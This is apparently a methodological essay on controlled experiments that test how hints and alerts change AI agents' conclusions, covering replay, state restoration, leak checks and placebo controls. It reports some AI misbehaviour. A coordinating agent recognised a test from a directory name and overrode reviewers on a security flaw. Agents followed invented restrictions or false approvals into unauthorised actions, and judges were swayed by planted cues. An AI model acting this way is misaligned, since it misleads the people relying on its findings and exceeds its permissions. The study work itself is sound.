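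Recorded replay is valid for the whole run when the recording covers everything the agent could do. Chhikara (2026) designed the experiment in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* to meet this condition. For each question, Chhikara fixed a sequence of three batches of documents and recorded the model's answer and stated confidence after zero, one, two and three batches. A simple controller read the confidence and decided whether to give the answer or fetch the next batch. Because the controller could affect only when to stop, four recordings per question covered every possibility.

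Chhikara used identical recordings to compare the model's raw confidence with a version adjusted to match how often the model was right. In both cases, the controller answered when confidence reached 0.7. For one model on the harder of two question sets, the adjustment raised accuracy among the answers given from 15.9% to 45.5%. But the controller answered only 7.3% of the questions instead of 99.7%, so correct answers fell from 15.9% of all questions to 3.3%. Because the recordings were identical, the change in confidence scores must have caused the whole difference.

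The same recordings could not show what a hint does, because a hint could change the answers and the confidence as well as the stopping point. An experimenter would have to record all four again with the hint present and compare the two sets. The comparison would show how the hint affected reading and stopping, but not any effect on the search, since every run would receive the same documents in the same order. Chhikara says the design is meant to isolate causes and does not imitate a retrieval system in use.

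Using an old run's outcome as the blind result can also mislead. Operators often pick cases because the agent failed on them. If they rerun those cases with a hint and some succeed, they may credit the hint, though some of those runs would have succeeded anyway. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) avoided this problem in a study of 30 failed runs in a simulated household. At a chosen point in each run, Zhang tried a different action and also repeated the original action many times instead of assuming that it would fail again. In the best-performing procedures, the different action raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over the repeats (adjusted interval 0.6 to 20.6). A comparison with the recorded failures would have counted every success after the different action as a gain.

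### Testing a restored state

An agent that can change its environment needs a working copy of that environment, restored to the same point for every run. The two common methods are to save the state and reload it, or to start from a clean environment and repeat the agent's recorded actions. Gonuguntla used the second method and checked each repeated command's return code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. The codes matched for 99.99% of 11,702 commands, and 707 of 708 reconstructions had no mismatches. Matching codes are good but not conclusive evidence of an accurate reconstruction, because a command can succeed both times and produce different output.

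Pakhomov and colleagues used a stricter test. For each state, they restored five copies and also let the original run continue without interruption. A script then chose the actions in all six runs, which had to end in an identical state with the same score. A language model might have chosen different actions by chance, and the experimenters could not then have told whether the model or the restoration had caused a difference.

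They tested two environments. AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid such as a weekly plan, passed for 200 of 200 states. AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps on top of a database, passed for 20 of 20. A perfect score does not prove that restoration always works, so they also calculated how low the true pass rate could plausibly be. When all n tests pass, the lower end L of an exact 95% interval is the rate at which a perfect score would have a probability of only 2.5%:

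Lⁿ = 0.025, so L = 0.025^(1/n)

For n = 200 this gives 0.9817, and for n = 20 it gives 0.832. The AppWorld result is therefore compatible with a failure rate of almost 17%. The 200 AgentCE-Bench states came from only 153 tasks, and states from the same task may pass or fail together. Counting tasks instead of states lowers the bound to 0.9762. A bound of 0.99 would require 368 passes without a failure.

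The uninterrupted run is essential to this test, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed on 24 AgentCE-Bench states with tools that failed at random 5% or 20% of the time. A random number generator determined which calls failed, but the snapshot did not save the generator's position in its sequence. Each restored copy therefore restarted the sequence, while the original run continued from the middle.

The five copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases, but they disagreed with the original run in 9 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. Saving and restoring the generator's position eliminated every disagreement. Rebuilding the state by repeating the recorded actions also worked in all 24 cases, because it moved the generator to the right position.

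Other checks would have missed this problem. The saved files had identical digital fingerprints, but those fingerprints cover only what was saved. The final scores also matched every time, because the script retried each failed call until it worked. A language model might instead have given up on the tool or drawn a conclusion from the error, though the experiment did not test this.

In AppWorld, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied the saved database files back into place, but the program kept using a version it held in memory and reported no error. They noticed that the restoration had no effect only because they compared the contents of the database afterwards.

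A script also cannot detect the loss of something it never uses. In the main AppWorld experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, restoration brought back the database and the transcript but not the Python session the agent had been using. The agent could read in its history that it had stored a result under some name, but the result was gone. All the arms were missing the session, so the comparison between them was still fair. But the comparison applied to agents taking over in a fresh session, and the experiment had no uninterrupted runs to show how much starting fresh mattered.

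Starting the blind and assisted arms from the same restored copy ensures that they differ only in the assistance. Comparing a restored copy with the uninterrupted run shows whether the results apply to the situation the operator originally froze. If the operator restores each arm separately, the operator also needs to compare the two restored copies with each other.

Hosted models can answer identical requests differently, so an agent that uses one may not repeat its behavior even after a perfect restoration. For such models, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend comparing many restored runs with many uninterrupted ones and requiring the results to agree within a margin set in advance.

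## Making sure the blind arm is blind

Faithfully restoring the stored evidence also restores any traces of the assistance in it. In the server example, the detection system may have written its alert to the same logs that the agent searches. Deleting the alert from the prompt would then leave a copy in the logs that the agent in the blind arm could still find.

Leaks like this usually make the assistance look less influential than it is. Let p₁ and p₀ be the rates at which the agent concludes "stolen credentials" with and without the alert. Suppose the alert leaks into a share λ of the blind runs, and those runs then behave like assisted ones. The experiment will measure

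p₁ − [(1 − λ)p₀ + λp₁] = (1 − λ)(p₁ − p₀)

The true effect in the server case is 0.80 − 0.45 = 0.35. If the agent comes across the log entry in 40% of the blind runs, the measured effect is only 0.21.

### Names, logs, memories and wording

An agent sees file and directory names whenever it lists a folder or gets an error message, so a folder called "credential_theft" can give the alert away. *Contaminated by Design*, from the security company Contrast Security, describes a similar leak in the company's own testing. The company was testing a group of AI agents on code with a known flaw that let attackers make a server send requests on their behalf. Three reviewing agents each reported the flaw as critical, but a coordinating agent overrode them and the flaw stayed in the code. In its reasoning, the coordinator called the flaw "intentional per the spec and per the research purpose of the repository".

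The path to the coordinator's working directory contained the word "vulnfactory", which referred to one of the company's research projects. Staff changed the word to "work", and the coordinator did not override the reviewers in later runs. The directory name may not have been the only cause, because the coordinator also cited the specification and the account doesn't give the number of runs before or after the change.

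The name revealed that the run was a test, but not the contents of any hint. Such a leak can distort the comparison even if it reaches both arms equally, because an agent that dismisses every finding as a deliberate part of the test will reach the same conclusion with or without an alert.

To check for such leaks, the operator can do a trial run, list every path, project name and environment variable in the tool outputs, and replace the informative ones with neutral names that are the same in all arms. Contrast Security recommends much the same, but warns that an agent may still recognise a test from its structure, for instance because the program is suspiciously short.

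The operator should search the logs separately for the alert's identifier, the name of the rule that fired, and the alert's main phrases. Other systems may also have reacted to the alert by opening a ticket, emailing an administrator or locking the account, so the operator should check every record written after the alert to identify the ones it caused. Deleting a line may leave a gap in a numbered sequence, and a locked account will show up later as failed logins. Ending the evidence in both arms just before the alert avoids these problems, but it also discards any later events relevant to the case.

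Memories and summaries can carry a conclusion from an assisted run into a blind one. A stored note such as "the backup account was compromised" leaks the conclusion even though it doesn't mention the alert. Each run should start from a copy of the memory store made before the first assisted run, and the operator can compare digital fingerprints to confirm the copy is unchanged. In a rehearsal, the operator can put a unique nonsense word in the alert and search for it in later blind runs. If the word appears, the runs share storage that nobody reset.

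The wording of the task can also reveal the alert. The instruction "Investigate the credential theft" gives away the conclusion, as does a tool named "list_compromised_accounts". *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), a review of bias in criminal justice, describes the same problem with witnesses who watch video footage of a crime. Investigators should ask whether the witness can identify anyone, because asking about a particular suspect directs the witness to look for that person. An operator can avoid leading the agent by having someone who has not read the alerts write one task description for all cases. The operator can then compare the final prompts line by line to confirm that the assistance is the only difference between the arms.

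### Evidence collected because the alert fired

Suppose an alert about stolen credentials leads the company to save a copy of the server's memory and pull a year of login history for the backup account. If the operator deletes the alert, these files remain, and an agent could guess why someone collected them. Even if it doesn't, it is reading evidence that would not exist without the alert.

The presence of a file can reveal a great deal. Say half of all alerts name stolen credentials, and the company saves a memory copy after 90% of those alerts and 10% of the others. The probability that the alert named stolen credentials, given that there is a memory copy, is

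(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The lack of a copy is just as informative in the other direction.

Selective collection also affects what the evidence appears to show. Dror gives the example of police officers who expect to find drugs on black teenagers, so they search these teenagers more often and find more drugs, which seems to confirm the expectation. Similarly, a year of login history for one account will probably contain some odd logins, which will look significant if nobody collected the history of any other account.

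One remedy is to collect evidence by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the alert. For example, the operator could take all logs for every account on the server, from 24 hours before the files were copied to 24 hours after.

Physicists have long worried about selection rules that people adjust after seeing the result. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, explains that an experimenter who knows how a rule affects the answer can, without meaning to, choose one that removes a few inconvenient events. The team of one experiment, KTeV, therefore hid the answer from themselves until they had settled their methods. Their software displayed

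hidden value = ±(true value) + C

where a random process chose both the sign and the constant C. Because they didn't know the sign, they couldn't even tell in which direction a change in method moved the result. They revealed the true value only a week before announcing it.

The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis to a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the group had corrected its raw data and chosen which experimental runs to accept, and it published no further results on free quarks after his suggestion. An operator can apply the same principle by fixing the collection rule before looking at the alerts or the agent's conclusions.

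If the evidence was collected selectively, the operator may be able to rebuild it from raw records. A company that keeps complete login records for all accounts can apply the fixed rule to them now, but it cannot recover a memory copy that nobody made at the time. The operator must then either leave memory copies out of both arms in every case, or keep them in both arms and report a narrower effect, which is the effect of reading the alert after it has already shaped the evidence. In the invented example that crossed the hint with the evidence, this narrower effect accounted for only 4 of the total 16 percentage points.

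### Knowledge already in the model

A blind agent may also know the answer from its training. If the server incident was famous and the company published a report on it, the agent could recognise the company's name and recall the cause. The alert would then seem to add very little, though it might add a lot in a new incident.

Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, proposes a way to measure the influence of such knowledge:

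1. Replace names with codes, such as "Gene_088", and use the same code for the same thing throughout.
2. Look for other details that reveal identity, and rescale, group or remove them. A mutation found in 42% of colorectal cancers, for instance, points to the gene KRAS.
3. Shuffle the rows.
4. Give the coded and named versions to the same model in separate, fresh sessions.
5. Compare the answers and translate the codes back.

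For each of four cancers, Cuccarese asked Claude to choose the 20 best drug targets from 100 genes, using only the data supplied. One version of the task named the genes and the other replaced the names with codes. Neither version included a hint, so the comparison measures the effect of the names. The two lists shared an average of 84% of their genes. KRAS ranked fifth under its code and first under its name. Claude justified the higher rank by citing existing drugs, which were not in the data.

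Both versions found all 11 targets of approved drugs, so this measure could not have shown an advantage for either. The experiment used only one run per version for each cancer, so some of the 16% may be run-to-run variation. In a second experiment, which involved choosing undervalued companies from the S&P 500, Cuccarese repeated the comparison five times. Revealing the stock symbols changed an average of 7 of the 20 choices. Two companies moved up in four of the five repeats, which is harder to attribute to chance.

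Names may matter much less when the evidence states the answer outright. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal. They varied what the models could see, down to just the DOI (the code that identifies a published paper).

| Material given to the model | Accuracy across the three models |
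|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96–97% |
| Title only | 79–88% |
| DOI only | 63–67% |
| Title and abstract, with the result reversed | 96–99% |
| Reversed result plus the original DOI | 95–99% |

In the last two rows, an answer counts as correct if it matches the reversed result. The models nearly always followed the text, even when it contradicted the real outcome.

The DOI results are only weak evidence that the models remembered particular trials. Always answering "yes" would have been right 58.4% of the time, and only one model's 95% interval was entirely above that figure. A DOI can also reveal the publisher, the journal family and the year, which may help a model guess. Windisch and colleagues suggest swapping DOIs between trials to separate the effect of these clues from memory.

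Brilli and Georgila (2026), in *Identity or Evidence?*, found that names matter more when the evidence reveals less. On 96 questions about biology papers, masking the names did not change accuracy when the model had the full supporting passage. When they blanked out the whole passage, masking the names lowered accuracy from 53.1% to 39.6%.

Names mattered far more in another of their tests, where the question was whether drug programmes that had completed mid-stage trials went any further. Claude Opus 5 was right on 78.3% of 286 gene-disease pairs when it had both the names and the evidence. Masking the names reduced this to 53.1%, about the same as always giving the more common answer. With the names but no evidence, it was right on 83.6%.

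Brilli and Georgila then asked the model to recall the recorded outcome instead of predicting it. It answered for 238 pairs and was right on 83.6% of them. It could also roughly recall how many drug programmes the database listed for each pair, which would be hard to work out from biology. An operator can run the same check before an experiment by giving the agent the case's names and date, but no evidence, and asking what happened. The agent should be allowed to answer "unknown". Cases that it recalls correctly should be analysed separately.

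Masking names often removes legitimate information. If the server account is called "svc-backup", the agent can infer that the account runs backups, which bears on whether a misconfigured job was the cause. Renaming it "Account_07" removes this clue. Cuccarese gives the example of drug names ending in "-mab", which indicates a type of antibody.

For the same reason, Brilli and Georgila don't treat lost memories as the only cause of the drop to 53.1%. The codes also kept the model from using what it had learned about each gene's function, and may have made the text harder to reason about. Describing the genes by their function instead did not hide their identities. An adversarial test recovered the exact gene from 114 of 120 descriptions, compared with 2 of 72 coded prompts.

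In *Measurement of Ω_m, Ω_Λ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae*, cosmologists faced a similar trade-off and aimed to hide as little information as possible while still preventing bias. In the server case, the label "backup account A" would hide the account's name but keep its role. Both arms and the text of the alert need the same masking. If the operator can do four sets of runs, using masked and unmasked names, each with and without the alert, will show whether the alert's effect depends on the model's prior knowledge.

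### Separate runs or one conversation

Even with clean inputs, the operator must decide whether to use fresh runs for each arm or have each run answer twice, before and after it sees the alert. Having each run answer twice avoids a second round of searching and shows which runs changed their conclusion, for example from "misconfigured job" to "stolen credentials".

The disadvantage is that the first answer can anchor the second. An agent that has just blamed a misconfigured job may defend that view when it sees the alert, even if it would have followed the alert had it seen it at the start. The alert also comes too late to guide the first searches. Some answers would have changed even without the alert, since the agents tested by Tsegai and colleagues changed some of their decisions when they reviewed them.

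Forensic scientists use a similar order, called linear sequential unmasking, to protect examiners from bias. A fingerprint examiner first documents the print from the crime scene and only then sees the suspect's print. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure limits later changes to the first analysis and requires examiners to document them. For an agent, the operator can store the first answer where the agent cannot edit it.

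However, a recorded first opinion may have little influence on the second. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) showed autopsy photographs from four fatal shootings to 252 people involved in death investigations. They randomly assigned whether each participant read background stories that suggested suicide or homicide, and whether the participant read them before or after seeing the photographs. Participants gave an opinion after each stage and could not change it later.

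| Final opinions that agreed with the story | Story after the photographs | Story before the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide story | 94 of 138 (68%) | 59 of 132 (45%) |
| Homicide story | 99 of 124 (80%) | 82 of 140 (59%) |

Participants agreed with the story more often when it came last, even though they had already given an opinion based on the photographs. Before they read the suicide story, only 18 of 143 opinions (13%) were that the death was a suicide. More than a third of the possible answers were missing in every group, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, this suggests that answering twice could exaggerate the effect of an alert as well as hide it.

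The operator can find out which happens by adding a fresh assisted arm. Suppose the agent concludes "stolen credentials" in 45% of blind runs, 80% of fresh assisted runs, and 65% of second answers in the two-stage runs. The two-stage design then measures an effect of 20 percentage points, while the fresh runs measure 35. Fresh runs should provide the main estimate if the agent will normally have the alert from the start, and the two-stage design should provide it if alerts usually arrive after the agent has begun to form a view.

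Human readers can't start fresh on a case they remember, so researchers often rotate cases among them. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for three kinds of genetic analysis, with 45 cases and 15 readers for each. Every reader worked on nine cases, three without AI, three with a general chatbot and three with a specialised agent. Three different readers saw each case, one under each condition. In one kind of analysis, readers reached the experts' conclusion in 51.1% of cases with the specialised agent and 22.2% without AI.

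On any single case, this design mixes the effect of the assistance with differences between the readers, and those differences average out only over many cases. An operator who can fully reset an agent can avoid the problem by running the same agent on every case in every arm. Rotation is still useful for a hosted agent whose memory the operator cannot clear, if separate accounts serve as the separate readers.

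### Testing the blind inputs for leaks

The operator can test for leaks that the earlier checks missed by asking a second model, or a trained classifier, to guess the hint's content from the blind arm's inputs. The inputs should include the prompt, file names, tool descriptions and tool outputs, but not the blind agent's own reasoning or conclusion. A language model can spot a telling phrase, but a classifier may do better with patterns such as the number of files or the spacing of timestamps, as long as the operator tests it on cases it was not trained on.

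This test is easiest to interpret when the experimenter draws the hints at random, because clean inputs then contain no information about them. Suppose each of 120 cases gets a hint that names one of three causes, chosen with equal probability. If the inputs reveal the hint in a share λ of cases and the second model guesses blindly in the rest, its accuracy will be

a = λ + (1 − λ)/3, so λ = (3a − 1)/2

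Guessing alone would give about 40 correct answers. If the second model gets 56 right, a is about 47% and λ is about 20%. If the agent uses the leaked hints as readily as it uses hints in its prompt, the experiment will understate the effect by about a fifth.

A score of exactly 40 would not rule out leaks. The 95% interval for the accuracy would run from about 26% to 42%, and the upper end corresponds to leaks in 13% of cases. The second model may also have missed clues that the agent would notice. To check the second model's sensitivity, the operator can plant a known leak, such as a revealing file name, in some of the inputs and see whether the guesses improve.

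Real alerts need a different baseline because they are often correct, so a second model that reads the logs well will often name the same cause even when nothing has leaked. The operator can give this model two versions of each case, one with the stored evidence and one with evidence rebuilt from raw records by a fixed rule. If the model matches the alert in 70% of cases with the stored evidence and 55% with the rebuilt evidence, the 15-point difference suggests that the stored evidence reveals the alert. Cases where the alert was wrong are especially useful, since sound reasoning from the logs is less likely to lead to the same answer.

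When the second model's accuracy is above the baseline, the operator can ask it which passages it relied on, but its explanation may be wrong. A more reliable method is to remove the suspected passages or files one at a time and repeat the test until accuracy falls to the baseline.

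## Neutral notes, false hints and random hints as further controls

Even if nothing leaks into the blind arm, the two arms differ in more than the hint's information. The alert in the server example makes the prompt longer, interrupts the agent, appears at a particular point in the conversation and comes from a detection system that the agent may trust. Any of these could change the agent's conclusion. An agent that was about to stop might search longer just because a new message arrived, and the operator would credit the detection system with an improvement that any message could have produced.

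Two arms cannot separate these influences, but further arms can:

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Neutral arm minus blind arm | The effect of getting any message of this form at this point |
| Assisted arm minus neutral arm | The effect of the hint's content, including any authority it claims |
| False-hint arm minus neutral arm | The effect of wrong content in the same form |
| Same hint under two source names | The effect of the apparent source |
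| Hint toward A minus hint toward B, with the direction drawn at random | How far the hint can swing the conclusion, without a blind arm |

### Splitting an effect with a placebo

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REFLECT*, describe a method for finding the mistake in an agent's failed run. It picks a suspect step, replays the run with a correction for that step, and uses any change in the outcome to refine the diagnosis. Pakhomov and colleagues report that correction accuracy in this work was 35.6% with no hint, 46.3% with a placebo and 78.7% with a correct hint. If B, N and T are the results in the blind, neutral and assisted arms, then

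T − B = (N − B) + (T − N)

78.7 − 35.6 = (46.3 − 35.6) + (78.7 − 46.3)

43.1 = 10.7 + 32.4

So the agent gained 10.7 of the 43.1 points, about a quarter, without being given correct content. These figures don't show why the placebo helped. It may have made the agent recheck its work, or the agent may have taken any message at that point as a sign that something was wrong.

An operator deciding only whether to send alerts needs only the total, 43.1 points, because in practice an alert always arrives as a message. The split matters to an operator who is paying for the diagnosis, since a standing instruction to check the work might produce some of the 10.7 points without that expense.

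### What the neutral message has to match

Pakhomov and colleagues name five properties that a neutral message should share with the hint:

- its role, meaning whether it appears as a message from the user, the system or a tool
- its apparent author
- its place in the conversation
- the number of turns it adds
- its length in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes

In a collection of 360 papers, they found no control that matched all five. Fifteen papers discussed such a control and reported lacking one. The count is only a rough guide to the field, because a language model read the papers and the team had assembled the collection for its own purposes. Their own neutral note matches everything except the apparent author.

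A message can match on all five and still be a poor control. The correct note in their experiment begins with a claim that it is verified. The neutral note begins with a statement that it contains no guidance, then repeats the letter "a" until it reaches the right length. An agent can easily tell that this is filler, so the correct note differs from the neutral one in its claim to authority and more natural wording, as well as in containing the correct value.

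In the server example, the notice about the hourly check would be more natural, especially if it came from the alert's sender and was padded to length with routine fields, such as a host name and a check number. But natural messages carry some information. The agent could read "check finished" as a sign that nothing is wrong, which would push it away from "stolen credentials" and make the alert's effect seem larger than it is. The operator can write two or three neutral messages and see whether the agent reaches the same conclusions with each.

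When assistance is long, the control needs real content too. *mimeo* (2026) describes a tool that turns an expert's public writing into a file of instructions for a coding agent. The experiment gave Claude Sonnet 5 eight engineering tasks under four conditions: no file, a single instruction of about 33 words naming the expert, a profile a model wrote from memory, and the file built from sources. The same model wrote both long files, at similar length and in the same format. The short instruction tests whether the expert's name is enough, and the profile from memory tests whether the sources add anything to what the model already knows. When judges compared the quality of the advice, no difference between conditions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

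### A random place to edit

Some assistance tells a model where to look, and its placebo is a different place. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested this with programs that language models had written and that had failed their tests. A standard formula gives each line ℓ of a program a suspicion score:

s(ℓ) = n_f(ℓ) / √(N_f × [n_f(ℓ) + n_p(ℓ)])

N_f is the number of failing tests, and n_f(ℓ) and n_p(ℓ) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run line ℓ. A line scores 1 if every failing test runs it and no passing test does.

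The model then had 16 attempts in each of three arms. In the first, it rewrote only the most suspicious lines. In the placebo arm, it rewrote an equally long stretch elsewhere in the program. In the blind arm, it wrote a complete new solution from the original problem, without seeing the failed program or test results. Jha drew the placebo lines only from code that the computer executes, because rewriting a comment can't repair anything and would have made the placebo too easy to beat.

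The main comparison covered 177 failed programs from three models. Rewriting the suspicious lines succeeded in 4.3% of attempts and rewriting the random lines in 1.1%. Counted by program, the suspicious lines led to a repair in 11 cases where the random lines did not, and the reverse happened once. If the location made no difference, each of those 12 programs would be equally likely to fall on either side, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

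2 × (1 + 12) / 2¹² = 0.006

Correcting for three comparisons raises this to 0.019. But the effect was not clear in any single model and fell short of the five-point margin Jha had set in advance, so Jha calls it suggestive.

The blind arm did much better than the targeted and placebo arms. Its fresh solutions succeeded in 10.1% of attempts and repaired 40 programs that targeted editing did not, while targeted editing repaired 3 that fresh solutions did not. The placebo arm suggests that knowing the location may help a little, while being restricted to a few lines hurts a lot. In 48.9% of attempts to fill in a gap, the models wrote back exactly the lines that Jha had removed. Without the placebo arm, a reader could conclude that the location was useless or even harmful.

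The arms had equal numbers of attempts, but a targeted attempt used an average of 21.7 tokens and a fresh one 371.1. A single fresh attempt still repaired more of the programs (10.1%) than all 16 targeted attempts together (6.8%), which used slightly fewer tokens in total. A hint can likewise change how long an agent works, so the operator should record tool calls and tokens in every arm.

Jha's results also apply to a best case, because they relied on more tests than a user would normally have. With the public tests alone, the method could pick out lines in only 44 of 488 failed programs.

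### The same answer as a note and as a finished action

Pakhomov and colleagues used four arms to test whether the form of a correct answer matters. They started from 319 frozen states in AgentCE-Bench, the grid-filling environment. In each state, an agent had already entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every state once in each arm, for a total of 2,552 runs. Each run was scored by the share of the next two or three unsolved squares that were correct at the end. These squares usually included the one with the wrong value.

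| Arm | What the agent's history contained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | The wrong action | 50.1% |
| Neutral note | The wrong action, then a message without content | 50.6% |
| Truthful note | The wrong action, then a message that identified it and gave the correct value | 65.8% |
| Finished action | A rewritten action, in which the agent seemed to have entered the correct value already | 43.7% |

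The grid still held the wrong value in all four arms. The truthful note raised the score by 15.2 points over the neutral note (95% interval 12.5 to 18.0). Presenting the same value as a finished action lowered the score by 6.4 points compared with the unedited history (4.0 to 8.9). The neutral note had almost no effect, at +0.4 points (−1.4 to 2.3).

Both edits showed the agent the correct value, so seeing it cannot explain why one edit helped and the other harmed. The agent may have treated the square as done and not returned to it, but that would explain only part of the 6.4-point loss. Other squares accounted for 4.1 points, and Pakhomov and colleagues say they have no mechanism for that. In a nine-arm follow-up, agents did 4.6 points better on squares that no edit had touched when the false record of a fix named the square the experimenters had quietly repaired than when it named a different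 one. This suggests that agents use their history to work out what remains to be done. But the effect was clear for only one of the two squares tested, and the team could not complete the experiment.

Of the truthful note's 15.2-point benefit, 11.6 points came at the square it named. A separate set of runs tested parts of the note. A note that flagged the error but gave no replacement was only 1.6 points better than a neutral note, and the interval for that difference included zero. A note with only the correct value gained 11.7 points over the unedited history, compared with 16.5 for the full note, so most of the help came from the value itself.

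A neutral note may itself change an agent's results. On 60 tasks in AppWorld, the simulated everyday apps, a matched neutral note raised Claude Sonnet 5's result by 6.7 points (2.4 to 12.1). The other two models tested showed no such effect, and the interval isn't adjusted for the number of comparisons, so this could be a chance finding. Even so, an operator who saw the neutral arm match the blind arm on one task can't assume it will do so on another.

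The main AppWorld experiment kept the wording of a message fixed and changed whether it was true. An agent had just written something to a database. The experimenters showed the next agent either the app's original confirmation or an error message, and separately either kept the change in the database or removed it. Tasks then succeeded at these rates:

| | Change missing from the database | Change present |
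|---|---|---|
| Agent sees a confirmation | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Agent sees an error message | 45.4% | 38.5% |

Compared with the error message, the confirmation lowered performance by 16.9 points when it was false and raised it by 10.4 points when it was true. The difference between these effects is 27.3 points (97.5% interval 14.2 to 41.5). Six other models later ran the same tasks. The difference was clearly positive at that level in six of the eight models tested. A false error message could also cause lasting damage. In tasks where the original step had added a database record, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs with a false error message.

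This design removes any effect of wording that is the same in both columns, but it can't remove an effect that depends on the column. Pakhomov and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because the error message includes an explicit statement that no data changed and the confirmation includes no equivalent. In the four-arm experiment, the truthful note and the finished action also differ in more than whether they are true. The note appears to come from someone else, leaves the wrong value visible and implies that work remains. Separating the effects of these differences would require a false note and a truthful rewriting of the history.

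The other limits they list concern how far the results generalize. They chose the states and wrote the edits themselves, and most edits had only one wording. The four-arm experiment used only two models, and both continued runs that other models had begun. The truthful note required a verified answer, which an operator would seldom have. Two of the planned analysis scripts also could not run on the data as collected, so some figures, including those for AppWorld, come from rewritten scripts whose results were confirmed by a second, independent version.

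### Deleting a sentence or replacing it

Assistance is sometimes a single sentence in a longer text, such as a stored memory. The operator can create the comparison arm by deleting the sentence, which shortens the text and may break its flow, or by replacing it with neutral filler, which keeps the length but adds something irrelevant.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, used both methods on handoff summaries. When an agent's history grows too long, the agent writes a summary, and a new instance of the model continues from that alone. Some summaries contain rules that nobody set, for instance that publishing a document requires approval. Chu restored the environment to the moment of the handoff, edited the summary and ran the new instance four times on each version, with the same random seeds. For 37 summaries with an invented restriction, the table gives the number of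 runs in which the agent asked for confirmation:

| Version of the summary | Runs in which the agent asked |
|---|---|
| Original | 126 of 148 (85%) |
| Restriction replaced with filler | 119 of 148 (80%) |
| Restriction deleted | 114 of 148 (77%) |
| A different sentence deleted | 126 of 148 (85%) |

Deleting a different sentence left the total unchanged, so there is no sign that editing the summary was enough by itself to change the agent's behavior. Replacing the restriction lowered the rate for 8 summaries and raised it for 5, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.58). Deletion and replacement differ by only five runs, too few to show that the choice between them mattered here.

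The last row is a proper control for deletion but not for replacement, because it doesn't measure the effect of adding filler. In later experiments, Chu corrected this by replacing unrelated sentences with the same filler.

In an earlier round on different tasks, the effect was much larger, and filler reduced requests for confirmation from 98% of runs to 59%. The later result may be weaker partly because removing a false rule does not tell the agent the true one. In one later case, the agent asked for confirmation in all four runs with the original summary and all four with filler, but in none when the sentence was rewritten to give the true permission. Comparing only the false and true statements would have hidden that removing the false statement had no effect.

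False approvals may be easier to neutralise. When Chu replaced them with filler, the number of runs with unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 out of 120, although Chu decided to pool those runs only after seeing the results. In a later set, the number fell from 17 to 11 out of 48.

### Changing the source and keeping the content

An agent may follow an alert because it trusts the sender. To measure this, the operator can change only the alert's stated sender, for example from "detection system" to "senior analyst" or "new trainee".

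*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) applies the idea to language models that judge which of two answers is better. The test labels the worse answer with the name of a strong current model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better answer with the name of an old, weak one, such as Mistral-7B. A judge that relies on reputation will tend to choose the worse answer.

Misleading labels alone leave two things unknown: how much accurate labels would help, and whether any label at all would change the verdict. The operator can find out by also running the labels the other way round and running placebo labels, such as "Model K" and "Model R", that carry no reputation. Suppose a judge picks the better answer at these invented rates:

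| Labels | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| Placebo names | 80% |
| Strong name on the better answer | 85% |
| Strong name on the worse answer | 62% |

Reputation changes the score by 85 − 62 = 23 points, the difference between accurate and misleading names. Compared with the placebo labels, misleading names lower the score by 18 points and accurate ones raise it by 5. Compared with the unlabelled prompt, misleading names would seem to lower it by 21 points, but 3 of those points come from adding names of any kind. The order of the answers should vary in the same way in every arm, because a judge may also favor whichever answer comes first.

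### False hints

A false hint distinguishes an agent that weighs hints against the evidence from one that simply obeys them. When the hint is correct, both will often reach the same conclusion. The false hint should have the same sender, layout and confidence as the real alert, and it should name a plausible conclusion, because the agent could reject an absurd one without looking at the logs.

The server example can be extended with two more invented columns. The credentials really were stolen, and the false alert reads "misconfigured job".

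| Conclusion | Blind | Neutral | Correct alert | False alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 45% | 49% | 80% | 22% |
| Misconfigured job | 35% | 34% | 10% | 66% |
| Software fault | 5% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Undetermined | 15% | 12% | 5% | 8% |

The agent seems to do some checking, though far too little to protect it from a wrong alert. Compared with the neutral arm, the correct alert adds 31 percentage points to the share of runs ending in the conclusion it names, and the false alert adds 32. These similar gains look like plain obedience, but the correct alert had fewer runs left to change, because 49% of the neutral runs already ended in its conclusion. It shifted 31 of the remaining 51 points, or 61%, while the false alert shifted 32 of 66, or 48%.

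The same figures show how reliable the alerts must be before they are worth sending. The right baseline for this decision is the blind arm, since the alternative to an alert is no message. If a share r of the alerts is correct, the agent's accuracy with alerts is 80r + 22(1 − r), and this exceeds the blind rate of 45% when

r > (45 − 22) / (80 − 22) = 0.40

The calculation assumes that real false alerts mislead the agent as much as the invented ones do. Real ones may mislead it more. A detection system usually raises a false alert because something in the logs looks like an attack, so the agent will find evidence that seems to support the alert.

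*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested false hints on judges that decide whether another agent has completed its task. After a judge gave its verdict, the experimenters ran it again with a cue for the opposite verdict in its system prompt. In the firm version, they told the judge that a senior expert had already reviewed the work. A weaker version, closer to a reviewer's passing remark, also changed verdicts.

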